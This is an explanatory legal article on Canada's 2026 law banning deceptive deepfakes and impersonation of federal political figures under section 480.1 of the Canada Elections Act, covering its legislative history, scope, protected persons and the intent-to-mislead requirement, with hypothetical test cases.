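# Canada's 2026 ban on deceptive deepfakes of political figures

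## How the ban came about

On 18 June 2026 Canada made it a crime to create or spread deceptive imitations of people in federal politics, including party leaders, candidates and election officials. The offence covers images that viewers are likely to mistake for the real person, copies of the person's voice, and recordings of words the person never spoke, but only if whoever makes or shares them intends to mislead. Parliament enacted the ban by passing Bill C-25, the *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026), which replaced one section of an older statute.

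That older statute is the Canada Elections Act, which governs elections to the House of Commons, the elected chamber of Parliament. Two officials independent of the government are responsible for it. The Chief Electoral Officer, Stéphane Perrault, runs federal elections and heads the agency Elections Canada. The Commissioner of Canada Elections, Caroline Simard, investigates breaches of the act and can start prosecutions. The section lists the people whose imitation the new offence covers. The Government of Canada's backgrounder *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026) calls them "electoral actors".

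A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording, made or altered by software, that realistically shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. The software may put one person's face on another's body, match a speaker's lips to new words, or generate a voice from samples of the original alone. Lawmakers and journalists use the word freely, but neither "deepfake" nor "artificial intelligence" appears in the current section 480.1 of the Government of Canada's *Canada Elections Act* (2026). When ministers promise to ban "sophisticated" or "realistic" deepfakes, they are describing their aim rather than the wording a court must apply.

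### The old offence and its gap

Section 480.1 dates from 2014. Its first version, the Government of Canada's *Impersonation* (2014), applied to anyone who, meaning to deceive, "falsely represents themselves to be" a member of one of five groups, or who "causes anyone" else to do so. The groups were the Chief Electoral Officer and his staff; election officers; people acting for the Chief Electoral Officer's office; people with authority to act for a registered party or its local association; and candidates and those acting for them. Parliament later added an exception for parody and satire, in force from 13 June 2019, but made no other changes to the offence. The wording in the Government of Canada's *Canada Elections Act* (2019) then remained unchanged for seven years.

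Party leaders were not listed separately. They would presumably have counted as people with authority to act for the party, or as candidates during an election.

The larger problem was the word "themselves", because it made the offender a person who lied about their own identity. Someone who phones voters and claims to be an election officer does that. So, arguably, does someone who calls voters using software that speaks in a candidate's voice, since the voters believe the candidate is on the line. But if an anonymous account posts a video in which a party leader appears to admit to taking bribes, the poster has claimed at most to have obtained a video, not to be the leader. The "causes anyone" branch doesn't obviously help a prosecutor either, because it requires a second person who lies about their own identity, and a computer-generated figure is not a person.

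Perrault set out this problem in Elections Canada's *Protecting Against Threats to the Electoral Process* (2024). In such a case, he wrote, "the threat actor does not impersonate anyone". He also looked at a neighbouring offence, section 481, which deals with material that falsely purports to come from a party, a candidate or the election authorities. That would cover a forged campaign leaflet but not a supposed leak, which is presented as something the campaign did not release. Perrault's example was an audio recording from Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a party leader seemed to talk to a journalist about buying votes.

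The old offence therefore covered deepfakes only partly. It applied to some extent to a cloned voice that spoke directly to voters as the candidate, but much less to a fabricated scene that voters watched or overheard. The second kind of fake is probably more useful to someone who wants to ruin a politician, because politicians rarely admit wrongdoing when they address voters directly.

### The proposals of 2024 and 2025

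Canadian election officials added deepfakes late to the list of problems they wanted fixed. Perrault sent Parliament a set of recommendations in June 2022, after the two previous general elections. He returned to the subject on 4 November 2024 and noted that his recommendations on artificial intelligence were new.

A public inquiry into foreign interference, led by the judge Marie-Josée Hogue, prompted Perrault's report, which he addressed to her and also sent to the Speaker of the House of Commons. Two of its 22 recommendations bear directly on the ban. He asked Parliament to extend section 480.1 to any misrepresentation of the listed people through "the manipulation, by any means, of a voice or image", and to keep the exception for parody and satire. He also asked that sections 480.1 and 481 apply outside election periods and outside Canada, and that they explicitly protect party leaders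 and people competing to lead a party or to become its candidate in a riding (an electoral district). The 2026 act left out another recommendation, for labels on AI-generated campaign material.

Perrault's chapter is about artificial intelligence, but the offence he proposed covered manipulation "by any means", so it would have applied equally to an editor splicing old tape. Although he was writing to an inquiry about foreign states, he said the risks from AI went beyond them. He argued for a ban on manipulating someone's voice or image "without their consent", but the formal recommendation leaves consent out.

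Bill C-65, the Electoral Participation Act, was already before Parliament as a government bill to amend the Canada Elections Act. The Minister of Justice had tabled the statement on its compatibility with constitutional rights, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-65* (2024), on 30 May 2024. The bill proposed a modest change on impersonation. In the text published by the Parliament of Canada, clause 78 adds one sentence to section 480.1, under which the offence applies "regardless of the medium of the representation" and regardless of how or where the representation is made.

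Perrault thought the changes in Bill C-65 were not enough to cover deepfakes. Elections Canada called them "minor adjustments" that did not address the threat at all. Michael Pal, a professor of constitutional law, disagreed. In testimony to a House of Commons committee, reproduced on openparliament.ca, he said that the older language had been broad but left it unclear whether deepfakes were covered, and that Bill C-65 had cleared this up.

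Perrault has the stronger argument about the wording. The extra sentence would have made clear that a video or a recorded call can be a "representation", but the accused would still have had to represent *themselves* as somebody else, or get another person to do so. Pal's reading works for the cloned voice on the telephone, where the bill might well have helped, but it is hard to see how that reading covers the fabricated confession.

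The bill died before any court could decide. On 6 January 2025 the government ended the parliamentary session, which ended every government bill that had not passed.

The inquiry's final report came out three weeks later. In *Recommendations to Better Protect Against Foreign Interference in Canada's Democratic Institutions*, Hogue (2025) adopted Perrault's main proposal almost word for word, recommending that section 480.1 extend to manipulated voices and images and keep its parody exception. She also agreed that the section should apply outside election periods and outside Canada.

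Her reasons were more guarded than his. She thought a ban might deter some people from working for a foreign state by raising the risk to them, but she did not expect it to stop the state itself. She warned that limits on political speech must be "narrowly tailored" to survive under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the part of the constitution that lets courts strike down laws that restrict rights without justification. She also conceded that a ban on deepfakes would deal with only "a relatively narrow set of circumstances", which is partly why she backed labelling as well. None of this became law in time for the 2025 federal election, which Canada held under the old wording.

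### Bill C-25 in Parliament

Government House leader Steven MacKinnon introduced Bill C-25 on 26 March 2026. He presented the measures as "targeted amendments" drawn from the inquiry and the two election officials, according to *New federal election bill seeks to crack down on deepfakes, long ballots* (Global News, 2026). Besides the deepfake ban, the bill dealt with foreign and untraceable money, privacy rules for federal parties, and protesters who had filled ballots with dozens of independent candidates.

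The case for acting had become more pressing by then. BetaKit's *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures* reports that earlier in the year, the deputy minister of foreign affairs and the prime minister's national security adviser had warned a parliamentary committee that deepfakes were likely to affect the next election.

This time the drafters went beyond a sentence about media and rewrote the offence so that making or sharing the imitation is itself forbidden, whatever the maker does or doesn't claim about their own identity. That closes the gap Perrault had described. The Government of Canada said in its backgrounder that the change would "ensure" the existing offence applied to realistic deepfakes, which leaves open whether it already did.

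The bill moved quickly through Parliament. The House debated it on 16 April, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, and it had reached committee by 24 April, according to myparliament.ca's *Bill C-25* (2026). The House committee heard witnesses in May. A Senate committee began studying the bill before the House had finished, a procedure called pre-study, and heard from Perrault and MacKinnon on 27 May. The appointed Senate, which must also approve bills, received it on 15 June and debated it in principle the next day. A government motion had already set the final vote for 18 June, and the bill received royal assent, the formal last step, that day.

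The bill had support across party lines. In the Senate debate of 16 June (Senate of Canada, *Strong and Free Elections Act*, 2026), its sponsor, Senator Farah Mohamed, said that it had the unanimous backing of the House. The House had passed it "without division", meaning without a recorded vote, so there is no list of who supported or opposed it. Leo Housakos, leader of the opposition in the Senate, said that his side disliked parts of the bill but that appointed senators should be slow to obstruct elected members on the rules of their own elections.

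Others were unhappy with the pace. Senator Colin Deacon complained that the Senate had received the bill on Monday and had to vote on Thursday, after only three meetings of the House committee and what he called a partial and rushed pre-study. Senator Denise Batters said that Perrault had proposed several amendments her committee had no time to examine properly, and that no witness had agreed to appear at the short hearing planned for the following day. She also recalled that both Perrault and the minister had given the committee a wrong figure for one of the bill's maximum penalties, and that officials took about ten days to send a correction.

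These complaints were about other parts of the bill, chiefly the privacy rules for parties, on which Deacon spoke at length. The deepfake ban had general approval, and nobody who spoke that day objected to it. The senators said a good deal about voter databases but hardly discussed how the ban's terms would work, so their debate would give a judge little help in applying section 480.1 to a doubtful case.

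Section 480.1 changed once between the bill's introduction and its passage. In the bill as introduced, which the Parliament of Canada published at first reading, the parody exception covered an "image, imitation or representation". In the act it also covers an "audio recording". Mohamed described the amendments made in the House as technical, and this one appears to be. The offence distinguishes between an imitation of someone's voice and a recording that misrepresents what they said. A comedian who rearranges a leader's real words into a ridiculous speech has made a recording without imitating anybody, and under the first draft would have had to argue that the recording was a "representation". The amendment makes that argument unnecessary. The rest of section 480.1, including the list of protected people, became law as the government first proposed it.

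### When the ban took effect

The new section 480.1 has been in force since 18 June 2026, the day the act received royal assent. The Government of Canada's text of the act delays only the renaming of certain ridings, by 90 days.

Subsection 554(1) of the Canada Elections Act ordinarily keeps a new amendment from applying in any election whose writ, the formal order that starts it, is issued within six months of the amendment's passage. The rule gives officials and campaigns time to prepare. Had it applied to the deepfake ban, the new offence would have been in force all summer and autumn, but not in an election called during those months, when people would have had the most reason to commit it.

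Parliament therefore set the rule aside for much of the act. A clause near the end lists the amendments that apply even if the writ is issued within the six months, which run to 18 December 2026. The list includes sections 46 to 55. The deepfake ban is section 48, according to the source note under the new wording in the Government of Canada's consolidated statute, and section 46 extends the offence to conduct outside Canada. The new offences for accepting campaign contributions in cryptocurrency are not on the list, so the six-month rule still applies to them.

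## What the offence forbids and whom it protects

The first subsection of section 480.1 forbids five acts when they are done with intent to mislead, unless the fake was manifestly parody or satire. The second subsection lists the people the offence protects. The section is less than a page long, and several of its phrases are ambiguous.

### The five forbidden acts

Paragraphs (a) and (b) carry over the old law. Paragraph (a) applies to a person who poses as a protected person, such as a caller who tells voters that he is an election officer. He needs no special equipment, and an email signed with a candidate's name would presumably also count. Paragraph (b) applies to a person who gets somebody else to pose, such as an organiser who gives callers a script making the same false claim.

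The other three paragraphs contain the deepfake ban itself. In the Government of Canada's current text of the act, paragraph (c) makes it an offence to create an image "likely to be mistaken for an image of" a protected person. Paragraph (d) covers an imitation of a protected person's voice that listeners are likely to mistake for the real one, and an audio recording that "falsely represents anything said by" such a person. Both paragraphs also apply to someone who "causes" another to make the fake, such as a client who orders one. Courts therefore don't have to decide whether a user who types a request into an image generator made the picture or only had the software make it.

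As worded, the offence is complete once the image or recording exists, even if nobody sees or hears it. However, a prosecutor would struggle to prove an intent to mislead if the file had never left its maker's computer.

Paragraph (e) applies to anyone who "distributes, transmits or publishes" an image, imitation or recording of the kind that paragraphs (c) and (d) describe. "Transmits" seems wide enough to include a private message to one friend. The intent that matters is the sharer's own. If a film student makes a convincing fake of a candidate as an exercise and a stranger posts it as a leak, the student has committed no offence because they didn't mean to mislead anyone. The stranger can still be guilty, because paragraph (e) refers to a type of image and doesn't require that its maker broke the law.

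Section 480.1 also does not require a link to voting. The same amending act created section 482.01, on false statements about how elections work, which does require the speaker to intend to affect the result or disrupt the conduct of an election, according to the Government of Canada's text. A fraudster who uses a party leader's cloned face to sell a bogus investment therefore appears to commit the same offence under section 480.1 as somebody trying to change the result in a riding. The fake does not have to damage anyone either, so the offence covers flattering imitations as well as cruel ones.

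Section 480.1 also has no exception for consent, whereas section 481, the neighbouring offence of misleading publications, applies only where the candidate, party or official did not authorise the material. A candidate might have software clone her voice so that she can phone voters in languages she doesn't speak. She would have consented, but listeners would still be likely to take the imitation for her real voice. Her campaign would be safe only if it had no intent to mislead, and that isn't obvious when it would like voters to believe they are hearing her.

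A smaller difference is that section 480.1 applies to "every person", whereas sections 481 and 482.01 apply to "every person or entity". A corporation is a person in Canadian law, but an informal campaign group generally is not, so a prosecutor would presumably have to charge the individuals behind the group.

### An offence that names no technology

Section 480.1 contains no reference to deepfakes or artificial intelligence, so a prosecutor doesn't have to prove what tool the maker used, or even that it was software. A mimic can create "an imitation of the voice" of a party leader without any software. A paper collage or a photograph of a look-alike can also be an image that viewers are likely to mistake for a candidate.

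A fake's technical quality matters only insofar as it affects whether people believe it. A clumsy forgery meets the test if people believe it, but a technically brilliant video of a party leader riding across the moon does not, because viewers would know it was fake. Since the test doesn't depend on the software used, the offence won't go out of date as the software changes. It also covers older methods of editing and mimicry, even though ministers presented the measure as a response to new technology.

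### "Likely to be mistaken"

The test for images and voice imitations is whether they are likely to deceive an audience. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that they deceived a voter.

The section doesn't identify that audience. A court might imagine an average voter, someone scrolling on a phone, or a careful viewer who checks the hands and shadows. The choice would decide many cases, because a closer look often exposes a fake that is convincing on a small screen.

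Context raises a similar problem because the statutory test describes the image and doesn't mention the post or page around it. If a maker prints "generated by AI" across the picture, the words are part of the image and should make a mistake unlikely. But a caption underneath is lost when somebody saves the picture and posts it elsewhere. It would be sensible to judge the image as the accused presented it, so that a maker who honestly labels a fake isn't liable if a stranger later crops the label off. The wording permits that reading but doesn't require it.

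Under paragraph (c), viewers must mistake the picture for "an image of" the person, which has to mean something like a genuine picture of that person. In everyday speech the phrase is looser, and a portrait or a cartoon is also an image of its subject. If paragraph (c) used the phrase that way, an AI-generated picture of a party leader would already be an image of that leader. Viewers who thought so would not be mistaken, and the paragraph would cover little except look-alikes. A court is unlikely to accept a reading that defeats the purpose of the amendment.

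But "genuine" also has two possible meanings here. It may mean only that the person in the picture really is the political figure. On that reading, a photograph of a leader pasted into a scene she never visited is still an image of her, so viewers who take it for one are not mistaken. Or it may mean that the whole picture is a true record, in which case the pasted photograph is a fake.

The French text, which has equal authority, slightly supports reading paragraph (c) as being about mistakes over who is in the picture, rather than where they were or what they were doing. In the Parliament of Canada's bilingual print of the bill as the House passed it, the paragraph refers to a "représentation visuelle" that is likely to be "confondue avec l'une de ces personnes", or confused with one of those persons. The French is clearer that video is covered. The English word "image" could suggest a still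 photograph, but a "visual representation" easily includes video. The general definitions in section 2 of the act, in the Government of Canada's text, don't include either "image" or "audio recording".

### Recordings that "falsely represent" speech

On its face, the "likely to be mistaken" test does not apply to audio recordings under paragraph (d), so a recording has to be false but does not have to be convincing. The phrase describes the voice imitation, and the recording has its own condition, that it "falsely represents anything said". The grammar of the French text supports this reading. The words for "likely to be wrongly attributed" end in a feminine participle, "attribuée", which agrees with "imitation" but not with the masculine "enregistrement" (recording).

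A plausible reason for this is that a fake can use a politician's real voice. When an editor splices a politician's recorded words into a new sentence, listeners can correctly recognise the voice but be deceived about what the politician said. A test based only on whether people mistook the voice would miss this kind of fake.

The phrase covers much more than splicing. If a podcaster says in his own voice that a minister has promised to abolish pensions, when she has not, his podcast is an audio recording that falsely represents something she said. Read literally, the offence covers him if he meant to mislead, even though he imitated nobody. Spoken misquotation is common in political argument, and it would be strange for Parliament to make it a crime in a section about impersonation without also making the same words a crime in a newspaper.

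Eve Gaumond, a lawyer and doctoral student at the Université de Montréal who studies the Canada Elections Act, noticed the phrase before the bill passed. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs' *Evidence* (2026) for 26 May records an MP asking her whether the bill might discourage legitimate speech. Gaumond thought it struck a good balance overall, but said the part on false representation of what someone said was "a bit too vague". She believed it was paragraph 480.1(1)(b) and promised to give the exact wording once the other witnesses had answered.

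She never did, and the questions moved on to voters' privacy and the registry of political advertisements. She almost certainly meant paragraph (d), the only part of the section that mentions anything "said", because paragraph (b) is about getting another person to pose. She didn't explain what she found vague, and the podcaster is only one possible example. Chris Tenove, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia who appeared later that day, called the changes to sections 480.1 and 481 "appropriate" and didn't object to the wording.

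A court has good grounds to read the phrase more narrowly. The other paragraphs all concern somebody pretending to be a protected person or making a likeness of one. The marginal title is "Impersonation", although marginal notes carry little weight in Canadian interpretation. The Charter Statement, the Department of Justice's review of the bill against the Charter, describes the change as covering "the manipulation of digital images and audio recordings". This suggests that Parliament meant recordings that pass for the person's own speech. Courts will probably adopt that reading, but they will have to supply the limit themselves. The drafters could have included it by requiring that the recording purport to be of the person speaking.

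### The protected persons

Subsection (2) contains ten classes. The Government of Canada (2014) text of the original offence had five.

| Paragraph | Protected persons | On the old list? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The Chief Electoral Officer, his staff and people with authority to act for him | Yes |
| (b) | Election officers and people with authority to act for them | Yes |
| (c) | People with authority to act for the Chief Electoral Officer's office, including the Commissioner | Yes, but without naming the Commissioner |
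| (d) | Leaders of registered and eligible parties | Not by name |
| (e) | People with authority to act for a registered party or its local association | Yes |
| (f) | Candidates and people with authority to act for them | Yes |
| (g) | Potential candidates | No |
| (h) | Prospective candidates | No |
| (i) | Nomination contestants | No |
| (j) | Leadership contestants | No |

Section 2 of the act, as published by the Government of Canada, gives several of these terms technical meanings. An "eligible party" is one that meets the criteria for registration. A "candidate" is a person whose nomination the election authorities have confirmed, and the status lasts until that person or their official agent has met a series of obligations under the act after the vote. A losing candidate can therefore remain protected after polling day. Leadership contestants are protected from when they enter the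 official registry for the contest until they have met similar obligations.

The most important addition is "potential candidate", which covers people without a confirmed nomination who have won a party's nomination contest, count as candidates under another section of the act, are members of the House of Commons, or have a party's support to run for it. Christine Normandin, a Bloc Québécois MP, told officials on 5 May that the concept seemed "rather subjective", according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs. Rachel Pereira, a director in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, replied that the act already defined it, but she didn't have the definition with her. Normandin's concern applies to only part of the definition, since anyone can check who sits in the House or who won a nomination. Party "support" is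 less clear, because a party may court a star recruit for months before anyone can say that it supports them.

Section 2 of the act does not define "prospective candidate", so its meaning has to come from how the act uses the term. In the Government of Canada's text of section 67, a prospective candidate is a person who files nomination papers with the returning officer, the official who runs the election in a riding. They can file only between the notice of election and the close of nominations. If section 480.1 uses the term the same way, it protects people as prospective candidates for a few weeks at most. The French version uses "personne qui désire se porter candidat" (a person who wishes to stand), which in ordinary French could describe somebody who announces a campaign two years ahead.

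The difference matters most to independents. A newcomer without a party can't qualify through a party's nomination or support, but section 477 treats people as candidates once they accept a contribution or incur a campaign expense, which makes them potential candidates. An independent who has announced a campaign but done neither has protection before the election only if "prospective candidate" carries its wider meaning. Party members in a nomination race may need the wider meaning too. Section 2 defines a "nomination contestant" as someone whom a party or local association has named in a formal report, so on that definition alone, a person who is already campaigning is not a contestant until a report names them.

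### Members of Parliament, ministers and those left out

A sitting MP has protection between elections as a potential candidate, even if she has announced her retirement, because the definition doesn't depend on whether a member plans to run again. The definition begins with people whose nomination at "an election" has not been confirmed. Every MP's nomination was confirmed at the last election, so the phrase must refer to the next one, or else the words about sitting members would apply to nobody. When Parliament is dissolved for an election, those who were members the day before remain potential candidates until their new nominations are confirmed.

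Almost all ministers qualify because they are MPs, since the list does not include ministers as such. A minister who sits in the Senate or has no seat would need to qualify on some other basis, such as authority to act for the party. A prime minister without a seat, as Mark Carney was for some weeks in 2025, qualifies as a party leader.

The list leaves out premiers (who lead the provincial governments), mayors, most senators, foreign leaders, judges, journalists, celebrities and ordinary voters. It also leaves out former prime ministers, unless they still speak for their party, although a fake endorsement from one of them might help a campaign a good deal. Section 480.1 doesn't use a phrase that could cover such people, "a public figure associated with a political party". In the Government of Canada's text of the act, section 91 uses that phrase in forbidding certain false statements, and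 the new section 481 allows a court to consider the use of such a figure's voice or image.

These omissions allow some fairly simple workarounds. For example, a forger who wants voters to believe that a candidate has quit the race could fake a well-known news presenter reporting the withdrawal. This is not an offence under paragraph (c), although faking the candidate would be. If the fake presenter also quotes the candidate, the literal reading of paragraph (d) might cover the recording, so the vague phrase that concerned Gaumond could help prosecutors.

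It is also unclear whether the offence covers images of invented people. Suppose a video shows a computer-generated woman in an Elections Canada vest who tells voters that their polling station has closed. She resembles no real election officer. Under paragraph (c), a prosecutor could argue that it is enough that viewers will take the video for an image of *an* election officer. The defence would answer that an image "of any of those persons" must resemble an actual person. The prosecutor's reading fits paragraph (a), where a caller can pose as an election officer without using a particular officer's name. Either way, section 482.01 should cover the false information about voting in this example, as long as the maker knew it was false and meant to affect or disrupt the election.

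### Reach in time and place

The ban applies all year. Section 480.1 doesn't confine it to the election period, which runs from the issue of the writ to polling day, and Department of Justice Canada wrote that the expanded offence "would apply at all times". The original wording had no time limit either, but Parliament changed the list of people the offence protects. Most of the political figures on the old list were candidates, a status tied to elections, while MPs, party leaders and leadership contestants can be targets in any month. Cathy Hawara, a senior official in the Privy Council Office, gave the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs the general reason for year-round protections: threats to the electoral system don't occur only during elections.

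The act as passed sets no expiry date for the ban in section 480.1. Gaumond had raised the idea of a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless Parliament renews it, in case AI became widespread and ceased to be a problem. Gerard Chipeur, a lawyer on the same panel, agreed that Parliament should require itself to revisit the subject soon because the technology changes quickly.

Under the new section 479.1, sections 480 to 482.1 "apply inside and outside Canada". A person of any nationality who makes a fake of a Canadian candidate while abroad therefore commits the same offence as someone who makes it in Canada, though it may not be possible to bring that person to court.

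### Six test cases

The answers below are interpretations of the text, not rulings. Each assumes that the maker intends to mislead and that the parody exception does not apply.

The easiest case, and the one Parliament had in mind, is an AI-generated video in which a party leader announces an invented policy. The picture falls under paragraph (c), the cloned voice falls under paragraph (d), and anyone who knowingly posts the video as real falls under paragraph (e). The case is slightly harder if the maker takes real footage and changes only the lips and the sound, because most of the picture is authentic and the defence could argue that it is still an image of the leader. The false soundtrack would still be enough for a conviction by itself. If the maker replaces the sound with subtitles, the prosecution must rely on the altered lips.

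Whether the offence covers a genuine clip cut to reverse its meaning depends almost entirely on the wording about recordings. Suppose a leader tells a crowd, "My opponents claim I believe hospitals should close, and I never have," and an editor keeps only "I believe hospitals should close". The face and voice are real, so nobody mistakes either. But the edited clip is a new recording that falsely represents what the leader said, so paragraph (d) seems to cover it even though no AI was involved. The answer is less certain for lighter edits. An editor who plays one complete sentence but omits the next, which qualified it, has arguably misrepresented the speech as a whole, but news programmes shorten speeches every night. If an editor slows a clip so that the speaker sounds drunk, every word remains in place, and it is unclear whether that falsifies "anything said".

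The two meanings of a genuine image lead to opposite results when a real photograph of a leader is given a false background, such as a rally of extremists. If viewers must be wrong about who is in the picture, the maker has committed no offence, because it really is the leader, but the offence applies if they need only be wrong about whether the picture is a true record. Perrault's 2024 proposal would have avoided the difficulty because it covered the manipulation of an image "by any means", and the Charter Statement's reference to manipulated images suggests that the government believed its own wording did the same. However, the enacted text refers to mistakes rather than manipulation, and courts traditionally resolve real doubt about a penal law in favour of the accused. A conviction therefore looks somewhat less likely than an acquittal, though this is the most evenly balanced of the six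 cases.

An impressionist who records a fake phone call in a candidate's voice can commit the offence, just as someone who generates the voice with a computer can. Paragraph (d) requires an imitation that listeners are likely to mistake for the real voice, and a good mimic can produce one. Whether listeners are likely to be fooled may depend on the setting. An audience that has bought tickets to hear a well-known impressionist is unlikely to be fooled, but a clip of the same performance on an anonymous account might fool many people. The person who reposted the clip as a leak would then face more legal risk than the performer. If the mimic telephones voters and says that he is the candidate, paragraph (a) also applies.

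A made-up written quotation falls outside the deepfake paragraphs, even if it appears beside a real photograph of the supposed speaker. Text on a screen is not a voice or an audio recording, and no one mistakes it for a picture of a person. Other provisions cover some made-up quotations. If the forger presents the quotation as a press release from the party or a post from the candidate's own account, section 481 may apply, because the material purports to come from them. Section 91 forbids false statements that a candidate or party leader has committed an offence, or is under charge or investigation for one, and false statements about matters such as citizenship, education and professional qualifications. It applies only during the election period and to people who intend to affect the result. An invented remark about pension policy, attributed to a leader in plain text, falls under none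 of the three sections. If someone reads the same remark aloud on a podcast, the unclear phrase in paragraph (d) becomes relevant.

The ban does not cover a fake video of a premier, however realistic, unless the premier is seeking a federal seat, running for the leadership of a federal party or acting with a federal party's authority. This is because a premier holds provincial office and leads, at most, a provincial party. Section 480.1 therefore does not generally prohibit a fake video in which a premier endorses one federal leader and denounces another in the last week of a campaign. The offence would apply only if the video also imitated a protected person or, on a literal reading of paragraph (d), if the premier in the video misquoted one.

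## What "intent to mislead" requires

Making or sharing a fake is a crime under section 480.1 only if the person meant to mislead, even if the fake fools thousands of people. The prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt both that intent and that the image or voice was likely to pass for the real one. Someone who means to mislead but makes an unconvincing video has at most attempted the offence, and the 2026 act lets the Commissioner pursue attempts.

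The amending act groups section 480.1 with "offences requiring intent". That separates it from strict liability offences, which don't require a prosecutor to prove a guilty state of mind. A third party accepting a cryptocurrency donation, for example, is a strict liability offence.

Few people say that they intend to mislead, so a court usually has to infer intent from what they did. A prosecutor would look at the caption, the account name, messages to friends, and whether the accused cropped out a watermark.

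Section 480.1 requires proof of intent, and MPs knew how much work this burden creates for investigators. On 28 May, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs debated whether to add the word "knowingly" to a privacy rule against giving people false information about why a party collects their data. Liberal MP Anita Vandenbeld opposed the change, saying the Commissioner had warned that the word would make the rule very hard to enforce. Conservative MP Blaine Calkins replied that this burden of proof was typical of Canadian law and that "intent matters".

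### Mislead about what?

Section 480.1 doesn't specify whom the accused must intend to mislead, or about what. This hardly mattered under the old offence, because the lie was always about identity. But a person who posts a fabricated scene may want viewers to believe that the video is a genuine recording, or to believe something about the politician, such as that she plans to cut pensions.

Most forgers want to mislead people about both the recording and the politician it depicts, but some want to do only one. Suppose a party member hears his leader insult voters at a closed meeting. He has no recording, so he recreates her exact words with a cloned voice and posts the result as a leaked tape. He is lying about the tape, but not about what the leader said. Suppose instead that an activist posts a video, plainly marked as AI-generated, in which the leader announces pension cuts she has never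 proposed. He is honest about the video but hopes viewers will believe the cuts are real.

If the intent must be to mislead people about whether the content is authentic, only the party member has it. If an intent to mislead about anything is enough, both do.

Official descriptions of the ban only partly clarify what "intent to mislead" requires. The Government of Canada's backgrounder refers to an "intent to mislead voters", and BetaKit quotes a description of deepfakes that "intend to mislead Canadians". Both phrases identify who is to be misled, which the statute does not, but neither specifies what they are to be misled about. MacKinnon came closer on 27 May, when he told the Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs that democracy has a fundamental problem when citizens "cannot trust in what they are seeing". His remarks, which don't bind a court, suggest he was thinking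 of people who want Canadians to believe a fake is real.

The authenticity reading also fits the rest of the section best. Paragraphs (c) and (d) mostly concern likenesses that people are likely to mistake for the real person, so the natural intent to require is an intent to cause that mistake. Section 481 specifies what the accused must want the public to believe, while section 480.1 does not, and a defender of the wider reading could argue that Parliament left this out deliberately. But the phrase "intent to mislead" comes from the old impersonation offence, where there was little need to spell out the intended belief, and the drafters may simply have kept it.

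### How sections 481 and 482.01 differ

Two neighbouring offences also deal with electoral deception, but they define the required state of mind more precisely.

| | Section 480.1 | Section 481 | Section 482.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Posing as a protected person, or making or sharing a fake of one | Sharing material that falsely purports to come from a party, candidate or election official | Making or publishing a false or misleading statement about voting, candidacy, counting or results |
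| Required intent | To mislead | To make the public believe that the supposed source issued or authorised the material | To affect the results or disrupt the conduct of an election |
| Express requirement to know of the falsity | No | No | Yes |
| Electoral purpose | No | No | Yes |

Someone who posts a deepfake from a fake campaign account may breach both section 480.1 and section 481, because a court applying section 481 may consider the use of a party's logo, a candidate's username or a person's voice or image. Both sections apply to people who share the material, but only section 480.1 applies to those who make it.

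Section 482.01 would cover a person who tells an opponent's supporters to vote on the wrong day. Perrault told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs on 7 May that the act already contained similar prohibitions, which prosecutors had used successfully. According to the Government of Canada's backgrounder, the new offence does not cover good-faith beliefs, parody or satire. But the section itself contains no exception for satire, so a satirist would have to rely on not having intended to affect or disrupt the election.

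Section 480.1 has no such requirement, which helps prosecutors when somebody posts a fake years before the next vote. It also means the offence can cover conduct unrelated to elections. For example, a man who clones his MP's voice to give himself a job reference intends to mislead an employer, and he appears to have broken the Canada Elections Act.

A court that found this absurd could cite the phrase "mislead voters" in the backgrounder, or the Charter Statement, in which the Department of Justice Canada said the new offences cover only "a very narrow set of circumstances specific to the electoral and pre-electoral contexts". But to acquit the man on that ground, the court would have to read a limit into section 480.1 that Parliament wrote into section 482.01 and left out of section 480.1.

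### People who share a fake

A woman who believes a fake video of a party leader taking a bribe and posts it to warn her friends commits no offence. She has misled them, but she meant to inform them. This is true even if a minute's checking would have exposed the fake, because the offence requires intent and she was only careless.

She is at greater risk if she suspects the video is fake. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, Canadian courts treat people who suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it as though they knew it. A partisan who thinks the video is probably fake, decides not to check and presents it as real could therefore be guilty. Someone who doesn't know whether it is fake and writes "big if true" is probably safe. If the woman posts the video in good faith and learns the next day that it is fake, she would commit the offence by posting it again as genuine. It is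 less clear whether she would commit it by leaving the first post up, because a court would have to decide whether that counts as continuing to publish.

Suppose instead that she believes the video is genuine but three years old, and she tells her friends it was filmed yesterday. She intends to mislead them, and the video is actually a deepfake. If intent to mislead about anything is enough, she seems to meet every condition in the section without knowing the video is fake. Courts normally presume that Parliament doesn't want to convict people who are unaware of the facts that make their conduct criminal, so she would probably be acquitted. The case is a good reason to require intent to mislead people about whether the video is authentic.

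A journalist who shows the same video to debunk it knows that it is fake. Section 480.1 has no exception for journalism, research or fact-checking, so he has to rely on his lack of intent to mislead. That should normally be enough, since he is telling his audience the truth, but he also knows that some viewers will scroll past the explanation and believe the video.

Canadian law on intent slightly complicates the position of a fact-checker who shows a deepfake to debunk it. In *R. v. Buzzanga and Durocher* (1979), two francophones had circulated a pamphlet attacking French speakers, hoping to provoke a reaction that would help their own community. The Ontario Court of Appeal held that people generally intend a result if they foresee that it is certain or almost certain, even when they have another aim. Applied mechanically, that rule could make any fact-checker with a million viewers an offender,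 because a few viewers are sure to think the deepfake is real. A court would more likely consider what the fact-checker was trying to tell the audience as a whole. Stamping "FAKE" across the picture itself would still be wise.

An activist who posts the video as genuine to show how gullible people are, and plans to confess the next morning, is in a worse position. He wants people to believe something false, if only for a day. His motive may persuade the Commissioner not to prosecute, or a judge to be lenient, but it doesn't remove the intent.

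### A campaign advertisement with a small notice

Suppose a campaign runs a realistic AI-generated advertisement in which a rival leader promises to raise taxes. The words "contains AI-generated content" appear in pale grey at the bottom of the screen for two seconds. The act does not require such a notice or make it a defence, so the notice matters only as evidence of whether the campaign intended to mislead.

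The campaign would argue that people who want to deceive don't label their fakes. The prosecutor would answer that the campaign knew viewers might mistake the advertisement for real footage and chose a notice they wouldn't read. The notice's size and how long it stayed on screen would matter, but internal messages would probably matter more. An email asking the designer to make the notice harder to see would badly damage the defence.

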